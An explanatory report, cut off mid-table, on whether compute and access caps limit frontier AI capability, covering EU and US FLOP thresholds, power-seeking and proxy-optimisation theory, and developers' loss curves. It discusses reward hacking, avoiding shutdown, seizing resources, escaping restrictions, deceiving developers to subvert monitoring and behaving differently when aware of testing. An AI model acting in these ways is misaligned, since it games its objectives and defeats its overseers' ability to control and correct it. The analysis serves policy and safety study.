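# Do compute or access caps limit frontier AI capability when the system's objectives stay unchanged?

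## What a cap restricts and what it leaves alone

Modern AI models require enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute", and governments and some developers now see limiting it as a way to slow AI development. Some rules and proposals limit how much compute may go into building or running a model. Others limit who may buy the specialised chips or use the finished model. Compute appeals to regulators for practical reasons. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that outsiders can detect it, because big training runs need a lot of hardware and electricity, that suppliers can refuse to sell it, and that it can be quantified. It is much harder to determine what a model has learned to pursue, and limits on compute or access do not change the goals of training.

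Suppose a developer trains a model to write software by rewarding it each time its code passes a set of automatic tests. A rival copies the tests, reward and training data but has only a tenth of the compute. Is the rival's model safer, only weaker, or neither?

A rival with the same objectives but less compute will most likely have a weaker system if it also uses the same method. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that, for a given model design and training algorithm, cutting compute generally reduces what the model can do. But methods change. The recipe in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model that anyone can download, with about 50 times fewer operations. A rival with a similar advantage could lose nine tenths of its compute and still end up with the stronger model.

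The compute budget does not change the reward, and it does not by itself determine whether the rival's model is safer. A weak model writes worse attack code for a criminal. It may also be too weak to notice a loophole in the tests, or it may exploit the loophole more often than the strong model does because it more often fails to solve the task properly.

### Where the compute goes

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26, the figure written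 into California and New York law. Newer chips are faster, and developers kept buying more of them. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010.

Most of that arithmetic has traditionally gone into pretraining, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4's loss on the company's own code was about 0.91. If the logarithms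 are natural, that is a perplexity of roughly 2.5, as though the model were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The tests in the coding example belong to this stage. Pachocki thinks RL mainly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, describes it more as teaching. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that models learn to solve science problems and write code during RL, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it.

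Running compute is the compute a finished model uses each time it works on a task. A model uses more of it when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without changing its perplexity.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that frontier AI laws largely assume that better models come from larger pretraining runs, while the big companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. This mismatch is still a problem for lawmakers. The paper also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but that part of the argument has held up poorly, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026.

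### Five kinds of limit

A cap on a single training run limits the total number of operations that go into one model. Ansari discusses a proposal for chips that would count their own operations and halt at a preset number, and notes that nobody has a working prototype. Whoever writes the cap must decide whether the total covers only pretraining or the RL stage as well. Either way, the developer can still look for better methods and let the finished model work on a problem for as long as it takes.

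A limit on the size of a chip cluster slows training. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. A cluster a tenth that size takes just under four months. On its own, a cluster limit delays a model of a given size without ruling it out, though a long enough delay may make the run pointless. Heim and Koessler point out that the same hardware can train models or serve them to users. A company with a smaller cluster can therefore also run fewer copies of the models it has already built.

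Developers also spend compute on experiments, most of which never become products. A regulator could limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making models more capable. Such a limit would target improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute a given capability requires and so let developers get more out of a capped training run. It would depend on records that outsiders have rarely seen. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well it oversees its AI agents, but does not propose a limit. A limit would also require agreement on how to separate capability research from safety research, and many experiments serve both.

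A separate cap can limit the compute a model uses on each task by restricting its reasoning tokens, attempts or hours. This reduces how much searching and checking the model can do before it answers, but leaves its parameters and what it learned in training unchanged. Anyone who controls the model can quickly lift this cap, or get around it by splitting a large task into several small ones.

Access limits apply to what people and organisations can obtain or use. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, defining the chips covered by their performance. According to Ansari, the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch firm ASML. Developers can limit access to their models by offering them only to vetted customers, forbidding certain uses, or keeping them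 inside the company.

Chip export controls are partly compute caps and partly access caps. A company that cannot buy the chips has less compute to train with, so the control works much like a cap on its training runs. The control does not restrict companies that can still buy the chips.

### Caps and thresholds

A compute cap forbids developers from using more than a set amount of compute, while a compute threshold only triggers certain duties, and a developer that accepts them may use as much compute as it can afford. The compute figures now in law are all thresholds. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. These limits would be caps, measured by perplexity and other indicators.

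| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Presumption of "systemic risk"; notice to the European Commission; model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, fine-tuning and RL included | Public report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework | Enacted 29 September 2025 |
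| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; also large clusters | Notice to the federal government; reports on security and on adversarial tests | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

The European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

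Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of models classified as having systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate the risks they find. Other obligations start at a much lower compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, and its provider must then provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

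Enforcement of the EU's threshold can lead to an access cap. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Restricting access to a model does not cap its training run.

The EU's threshold is also becoming outdated. Recital 111 of the Act (also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) describes it as an initial threshold that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Writing in April 2026 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Bertuzzi also found that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one.

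California's law sets its threshold ten times higher and specifies which compute counts toward it. According to AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when releasing a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies the definition almost word for word and shortens the deadline for incident reports. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes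 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both state laws use a compute threshold to determine whose models they cover, then describe in some detail the conduct or harm that developers must report. Reportable critical safety incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California's legislators also wrote in the act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

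The forerunner, Executive Order 14110, required developers using more than 10^26 operations to train a model to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of adversarial tests. It also set a threshold for computing clusters, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations per second together with networking of 100 gigabits per second.

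None of these rules counts the compute that a finished model uses on a task. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed a still narrower count that covered only pretraining. Fine-tuning then usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that changes made after pretraining could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A small amount of compute after pretraining could therefore produce a large gain in capability, and their case for leaving it out looks weaker now that developers rely heavily on RL.

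Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capability and a cruder one for risk. They would use a compute threshold as an initial filter, then use tests of the actual model to decide which precautions it needs. One advantage of this filter is that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins. But it also has weaknesses. Ansari finds that the EU and US thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

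### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up, which is a prediction score in pretraining and a reward in RL. A propensity is what the trained model tends to do when it is able to. Models trained on the same objective can have different propensities. In the coding example, the objective is the number of tests passed. One model might learn to write sound code, while another might learn to spot what the tests check and write code that satisfies only those tests, which researchers call reward hacking. If the tests are poor, both models earn the same reward, and nobody could tell from the objective which model had learned which behavior. So even when the objective stays unchanged, two runs with different amounts of compute may produce models with different propensities.

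To do harm, an AI system needs all three of capability, propensity and opportunity. To break into a company's server, for example, the coding model must have the capability to find and exploit a flaw. It must also have the propensity to do so, either unprompted or when someone asks. And it needs an opportunity, such as a network connection, a set of stolen passwords or a user with bad intentions.

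Compute caps limit a model's capability, while access caps limit its opportunities to use that capability. A model on a machine without a network connection keeps its skills but has nowhere to use them. Neither kind of cap acts directly on propensity, which a developer has to change through training, for example by fixing the tests or penalising the trick. Greater capability makes a bad propensity more dangerous but does not create one. Heim and Koessler write that more capable models may pose greater risks "if they are misused or if they pursue misaligned objectives".

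The frame is a checklist of three factors that affect one another. A more capable model may escape the restricted environment meant to deny it opportunity. Better models also gain opportunity because people use them more widely and rely on them more heavily, which is one of Heim and Koessler's reasons for expecting risk to rise with compute. Reinforcement learning changes what a model can do and what it tends to do at the same time.

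A cap's indirect effects on propensity are the hardest to predict, and they may not favour smaller models. IT之家 relays scores from Kaplan on Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores improve as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The comparison covers four commercial models and isn't a controlled experiment, and Kaplan adds that the scores are harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested. Still, the figures don't support the idea that smaller models behave better. A cap may also change how developers train. Kaplan worries that limiting pretraining alone could push them to rely more on RL, where a badly designed reward can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

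## Theory: the same goal with fewer resources

Philosophers and computer scientists asked how limits affect a system with a bad goal well before governments wrote compute rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that outperform people at nearly everything. Chapter 9 compares a developer to an employer who cannot be sure that an employee shares the employer's aims. Bostrom offers two kinds of remedy: capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do so that it would behave well even if nobody could stop it.

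A summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing cuts the system's connections to the outside world. Incentive methods put the system in a situation where cooperating benefits it. Tripwires shut the system down when a test detects something dangerous. Stunting limits the system's resources, for example by running it on slow hardware or giving it little memory or data.

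A compute cap is a form of stunting. Some access caps resemble boxing, though they mostly keep people away from the model.

Bostrom thought capability control could only be temporary. As the IEET summary explains, developers would have to put any control method in place before a system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful for anyone to restrain. A participant in *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, also recalls Bostrom's point that the right amount of stunting is hard to find, because the system has to be capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to improve itself past the limit. Chapter 12 therefore turns to giving the system acceptable values.

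Bostrom had in mind an owner holding back one machine, whereas a legal cap would apply to many developers. Today's models also don't have that kind of advantage over humanity. The problem of degree still applies, because if a new training recipe needs 50 times fewer operations, as Magic's did, a hardware limit that stunted last year's model may barely limit this year's.

### Why nearly any goal makes resources useful

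The case for worrying about a system with a harmless-looking goal starts from what the system would need to achieve that goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless designers explicitly counteracted these "drives".

In a later article, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would let it search further ahead, and money would buy chess books and tutors. If breaking into computers or robbing banks is the best way to get these things, the goal gives the robot no reason to avoid doing so. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it also has a reason to prevent that. The same reasoning applies to other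 goals, since a system built to cure a disease or prove theorems could also use more computers and money.

The argument also applies to efficiency. The robot has to find a better search algorithm only once to benefit in every later game. A limit on hardware therefore gives a system with this goal a reason to work around the limit, either by getting more hardware or by getting more out of the hardware it has.

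A simple illustrative calculation shows how scarcity could affect the first of these. If a system's payoff is the natural logarithm of the resources it holds, every doubling adds the same amount. Ten more units then add ln(20/10), or 0.69, to the payoff of a system holding 10 units, but ln(110/100), or 0.095, to that of a system holding 100. The system with fewer resources gains about seven times as much.

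The poorer system also has reason to take bigger risks. Suppose either system loses 0.1 if it tries to get the ten units and fails. The poorer one gains on average if its chance of success is above 13%, while the richer one needs about 51%. But the poorer system has less computing power to plan the attempt and less money to pay for it, so its chance of success may well be lower. The calculation doesn't show whether, in a real system, this would outweigh the stronger incentive to acquire resources.

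The result also depends on the payoff being logarithmic. If the payoff rose linearly, ten units would be worth the same to both systems. If the goal needed only ten units in total, neither system would gain from more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions. Suppose it is indifferent to what happens in one region, such as the one where people live. The agent may have a plan there that replaces whatever resources it used and produces new ones, which the paper calls a "cheap lunch". If the agent has enough resources to start that plan, and the new resources let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it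 otherwise could, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

Even if the agent cares a little about the region, the theorem still holds and the region is not protected when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose by changing the region's state.

These conditions mean a cap could work. An agent that is indifferent to people may lack the initial resources or the technology to exploit them. In the model, the agent also trades and cooperates when that gains it more resources than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this result to answer critics who expect intelligent machines to become cooperative by nature. They argue that the critics are right only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The same point supports limits, because an agent kept below that level would have a selfish reason to cooperate, even with its goal unchanged.

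So far, the agent has gathered resources only as a means to something else, but a badly designed reward can turn the means into the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small error in the reward can do this. In its main example, an agent passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its true goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, *M*, but then sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a very long time. If the designers mistakenly attach a reward of *M*/20 to the intermediate state, the agent can collect that amount at every step by staying there. With *M* at 1,000 and a round trip of 100 steps (numbers chosen for illustration), finishing the task earns 10 per step and staying put earns 50, so an agent that maximises this reward never finishes. A cap on the agent's resources would limit how much it could accumulate but would not correct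 the reward.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro's argument covers nearly all goals, so it is hard to check one goal at a time. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides a way to count goals. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an environment. Each consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to any given next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward over time as possible. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

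Their definition of power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*, it is:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can earn starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent did nothing to bring about. E is the average over a range of reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent must accept whatever reward is there. POWER rises to 2/3 if the agent can choose the better of two states to stay in, and to 3/4 if it can choose the best of three.

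The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose such an agent must choose between two paths that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. For most reward functions, the path to the larger set is then at least as likely to be optimal. "Most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

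Shutdown is the important case because it is usually a single state with no way out. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With a thousand possible end states, a random order would make shutdown the best one once in a thousand times. Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost ends the game. For most reward functions on the game's states, including ones unlike the usual score, the optimal player avoids the ghost.

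The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to see which one it is in. The environment must also have the right symmetries, so that one set of outcomes includes a copy of the other. The theorem counts every shuffled reward function equally, but developers choose rewards on purpose and may be more likely to pick some than others. Turner and colleagues also give an example where the action that leads to more power is usually not optimal. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

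The assumption that matters most for compute caps is that the policy is optimal. Trained models are not optimal policies. Training adjusts them gradually, and the result depends on the data they see. Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. They still expect the main conclusions to generalise, because researchers keep trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the broader argument that power is useful for so many goals that we should expect advanced systems to seek it.

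An appendix to the Turner paper, which bears more directly on caps, describes an agent that can go left or right. Going left leads to two end states, both easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but reaching two of them requires one exact action each, out of 10 to the power 10^10, a number with ten billion digits. An optimal agent knows every action, so it has more power on the right because it can choose the best of three outcomes. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two special actions. It can reach only one outcome on the right, so going left gives it more power.

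With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's own power at the start is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. The environment and the range of goals are the same in all three cases. This is probably the clearest theoretical picture of what a cap might do. Less search reduces the agent's usable power and can also lead it to a different outcome, but the agent still has reason to prefer having more options among the ones it can find.

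### Pushing too hard on an incomplete goal

The power-seeking theorems concern what an agent would do under many possible goals. A more ordinary problem is that developers can measure only part of what they want. In the coding example, the tests check whether the program gives the right answers, but may not check whether it is secure or whether others can maintain it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation. A person cares about *L* features of the world but can include only *J* < *L* of them in the objective. More of each feature is always better, but resources are limited, so getting more of one eventually means accepting less of another. A robot gradually changes the world to raise the written objective, called the proxy. It ignores the missing features except where they limit how far it can raise the proxy.

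Their example is a social media feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers include only those two in the proxy objective. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

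The table follows one path through this example. The starting values and the rule that no feature can fall below zero are illustrative choices.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the users and owner | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

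A limit that stopped the system at the second row would produce the best possible result from a flawed objective. A more capable system with the same objective would continue past that row and eventually do harm. Its proxy score would keep improving, so anyone watching only that score would see no reason to stop it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one missing feature can fall far enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, fully optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. The theorem does not guarantee this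 when features cannot fall far enough, as in the table, where the floor at zero limits the loss. The result does not depend on the optimisation algorithm, because it concerns where the process ends up.

Stopping early can therefore leave a gain, but only if the early steps are beneficial. In the worst case, the robot destroys much of something the objective leaves out to improve the proxy slightly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the only safe response to such a robot is to turn it off immediately. A weak coding model would behave this way if it deleted a customer's database to pass one more test. A cap offers little protection against destructive shortcuts like this because they don't take much capability.

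To get a better result, they assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up a feature missing from the proxy only when doing so helps the proxy. They also assume that the designers chose the features that matter most at the start, as measured by "sensitivity", roughly how much true utility improves per unit of resources spent on a feature. In the table, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, against 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the first trades are worth making. By the second row all four are at 0.1, and moving more resources to the proxy features no longer helps.

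Under these assumptions, there is a region around the starting point in which a higher proxy score means higher true utility. The proof shows that if the robot moves the world a small distance *d*, the gain is at least roughly *a* × *d* − *b* × *d*². The first term is the benefit of moving resources towards features that matter more, and the second accounts for how that benefit changes as the world changes. The first term is larger when *d* is less than *a*/*b*, so the guarantee holds within that distance.

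A compute cap keeps a system inside this region only if it stops the system rather than slowing it down. In the model, the robot eventually optimises the proxy fully, so a slower robot passes through the same rows of the table and reaches the last one later. A limit on cluster size could likewise only delay the system if the developer trains for longer.

Slowing the system down can still help if people use the time to intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who checks the world at regular intervals and either turns the robot off or gives it a new proxy objective. If the robot moves slowly enough to stay within the safe region between checks, each step improves the outcome until the most important features matter equally and no better proxy is available. The robot must also let the person make the change. In this version, however, the objective changes, and correcting it produces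 the lasting gain.

### Quantilizers

A designer could also limit how hard a system optimises without reducing its hardware or changing its goal. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for this called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. An ordinary maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks those actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. With *q* = 0.01, it chooses from the best 1% of what a person might do, and with *q* = 1, it imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the person might take.

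The attraction is a guarantee that applies to harms nobody thought to write down. Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution, and Q(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer throws away everything outside the top fraction *q* and scales up what remains so that the probabilities again add up to one. The scaling factor is 1/*q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

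Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of each action, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by that cost and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ D(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the base behaviour. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base behaviour. If the base behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the designer does not know which actions are dangerous. But if the base behaviour causes a disaster one time in a hundred, the bound is a probability of one, so it gives no protection.

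Some limits on running compute have a similar effect. Suppose a model generates *n* independent attempts at a task and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The program can choose a harmful action only if it appears among the attempts, and the probability of this is at most *n* times the probability for a single attempt. A limit of 100 attempts therefore gives the same factor of 100. This bound holds because the attempts all come from the same model. A cap on training compute doesn't guarantee such a bound, because reinforcement learning changes the model and can make a rare action common, and the number of operations alone doesn't limit how much more likely that action becomes.

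A quantilizer's guarantee also weakens when it makes many decisions. If it chooses separately each time with *q* = 0.01, two decisions can multiply the expected harm from a harmful combination by 10,000, and ten decisions by 10^20. Each choice may look ordinary even though a person would almost never make the whole sequence of choices. Quantilizing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 100 but requires a base distribution over whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games and that much depends on how the designer specifies the base distribution.

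Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another weakness by splitting true performance into an explicit reward that the agent receives and an implicit part that the designer left out. The bound is useful if the implicit part can only do a limited amount of good. Otherwise, some base actions may cause great hidden harm while others bring equally great hidden benefits, so the average looks fine. A quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only pure imitation of the base behaviour has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the same problem, describes limits on either one as unrealistic for a general-purpose system, whose actions could have enormous consequences.

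Carey also tested the method on three simple control tasks and games, giving the agents rewards that differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the agent had to make a simulated figure hop forward, but its reward measured how far the figure leaned. An agent trained to maximise that reward made the figure lean over and fall. In a pinball game, another agent learned to trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. In all three environments, the maximisers earned high rewards but performed badly by the designer's standard. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers.

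A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat simple imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These small experiments, with five runs per method, suggest that optimising less can prevent gaming but add little to what the designer could get by copying people.

### Where a safe cap would lie

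A system with no resources is harmless whatever its goal, and the theorems describe agents capable enough to be dangerous with that same goal. So a cap can keep a system with a bad objective harmless by holding its capability below some level, though that level is hard for a regulator to find. This holds at least if the system cannot do serious damage with few resources.

The incomplete-proxy theorem shows why it is hard to know where the safe region ends. The limit lies somewhere beyond *a*/*b*, but *a* and *b* both depend on how much people care about the features missing from the objective. A designer who knew that could have written a better objective. Benson-Tilsen and Soares state that their model cannot predict when an agent with limited abilities would begin to take resources in dangerous ways, only that a sufficiently powerful one probably would if it found out how.

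None of these results are in units that a law could use, either. They refer to resources held, distance moved or the probability of an action, and no formula converts these into FLOP. The dangerous level would also depend on the system's opportunities to do damage. Even for reward hacking, which researchers can measure directly, the theory does not predict how much compute a model needs before it starts to reward hack.

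## Developers' training records: how much capability training compute buys

AI developers know how many operations it took to train each of their models and how well each performs, but they seldom publish either. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released part of these records, and Anthropic gave an outside group access to much more of its data. Any estimate, in FLOP, of how far a limit would set back a leading developer will have to come from data like these. So far the companies have disclosed a good deal about their models' capabilities but very little about the compute used to train each one.

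### Two loss curves

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* charts the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, to an unreleased internal model. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

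The numbers are close together because they are averages over single tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the calculation uses natural logarithms, so *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the probability a model typically assigned to the right token. This probability was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the mathematics model. Small advantages on each token multiply over a longer passage. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a loss of 0.904. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about 1.8 million (*e*^14.4) times the probability that GPT-4o gives it.

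Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models OpenAI disclosed, leaving out the internal one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published their analysis as *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one.

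More compute alone would not normally produce a curve of this shape. Researchers usually describe the relation between loss *L* and training compute *C* with a scaling law:

L(*C*) = *E* + *A*/*C*^α

*E* is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, and *A* and α are constants fitted to past training runs. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and *E* shrinks by the same percentage every year. For example, if the gap starts at 0.40 and shrinks by a tenth annually, the loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. For the loss to fall by more each year, compute must grow faster than before, or methods and data must improve.

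OpenAI's curve does not show how much each of these causes contributed. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. Raschka would like the same chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside the company can work out how much a given amount of compute lowers the loss.

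Some also doubt the measurement. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the chart may not correct for the change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

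Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, and that its lowest point is for the most capable system used inside the company. Loss falls over time in both companies' charts. But each company tests on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the curves, not their heights.

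Two models that predict text equally well can have different losses per token if their tokenizers differ. Suppose each has a total loss of 225 nats on the same 1,000-byte file, but one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 300. The first model's loss is 0.90 nats per token and the second's is 0.75. Dividing by bytes instead gives both about 0.32 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that developers may need to report loss this way. They would also have to test on the same text, because one company's code may be easier to predict than another's.

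Microsoft has made one direct comparison with an OpenAI model, using OpenAI's tokenizer and a test set that OpenAI let it use. According to thezvi, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The same loss, very different capability

A regulator who wanted to limit capability by limiting loss would need the two to move together. Kaplan tested this on OpenAI's figures by setting each model's loss beside its score on a capability index. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic calculates its own version, which it calls AECI. IT之家 gives the values:

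| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score | Under a rule against going below 0.89 |
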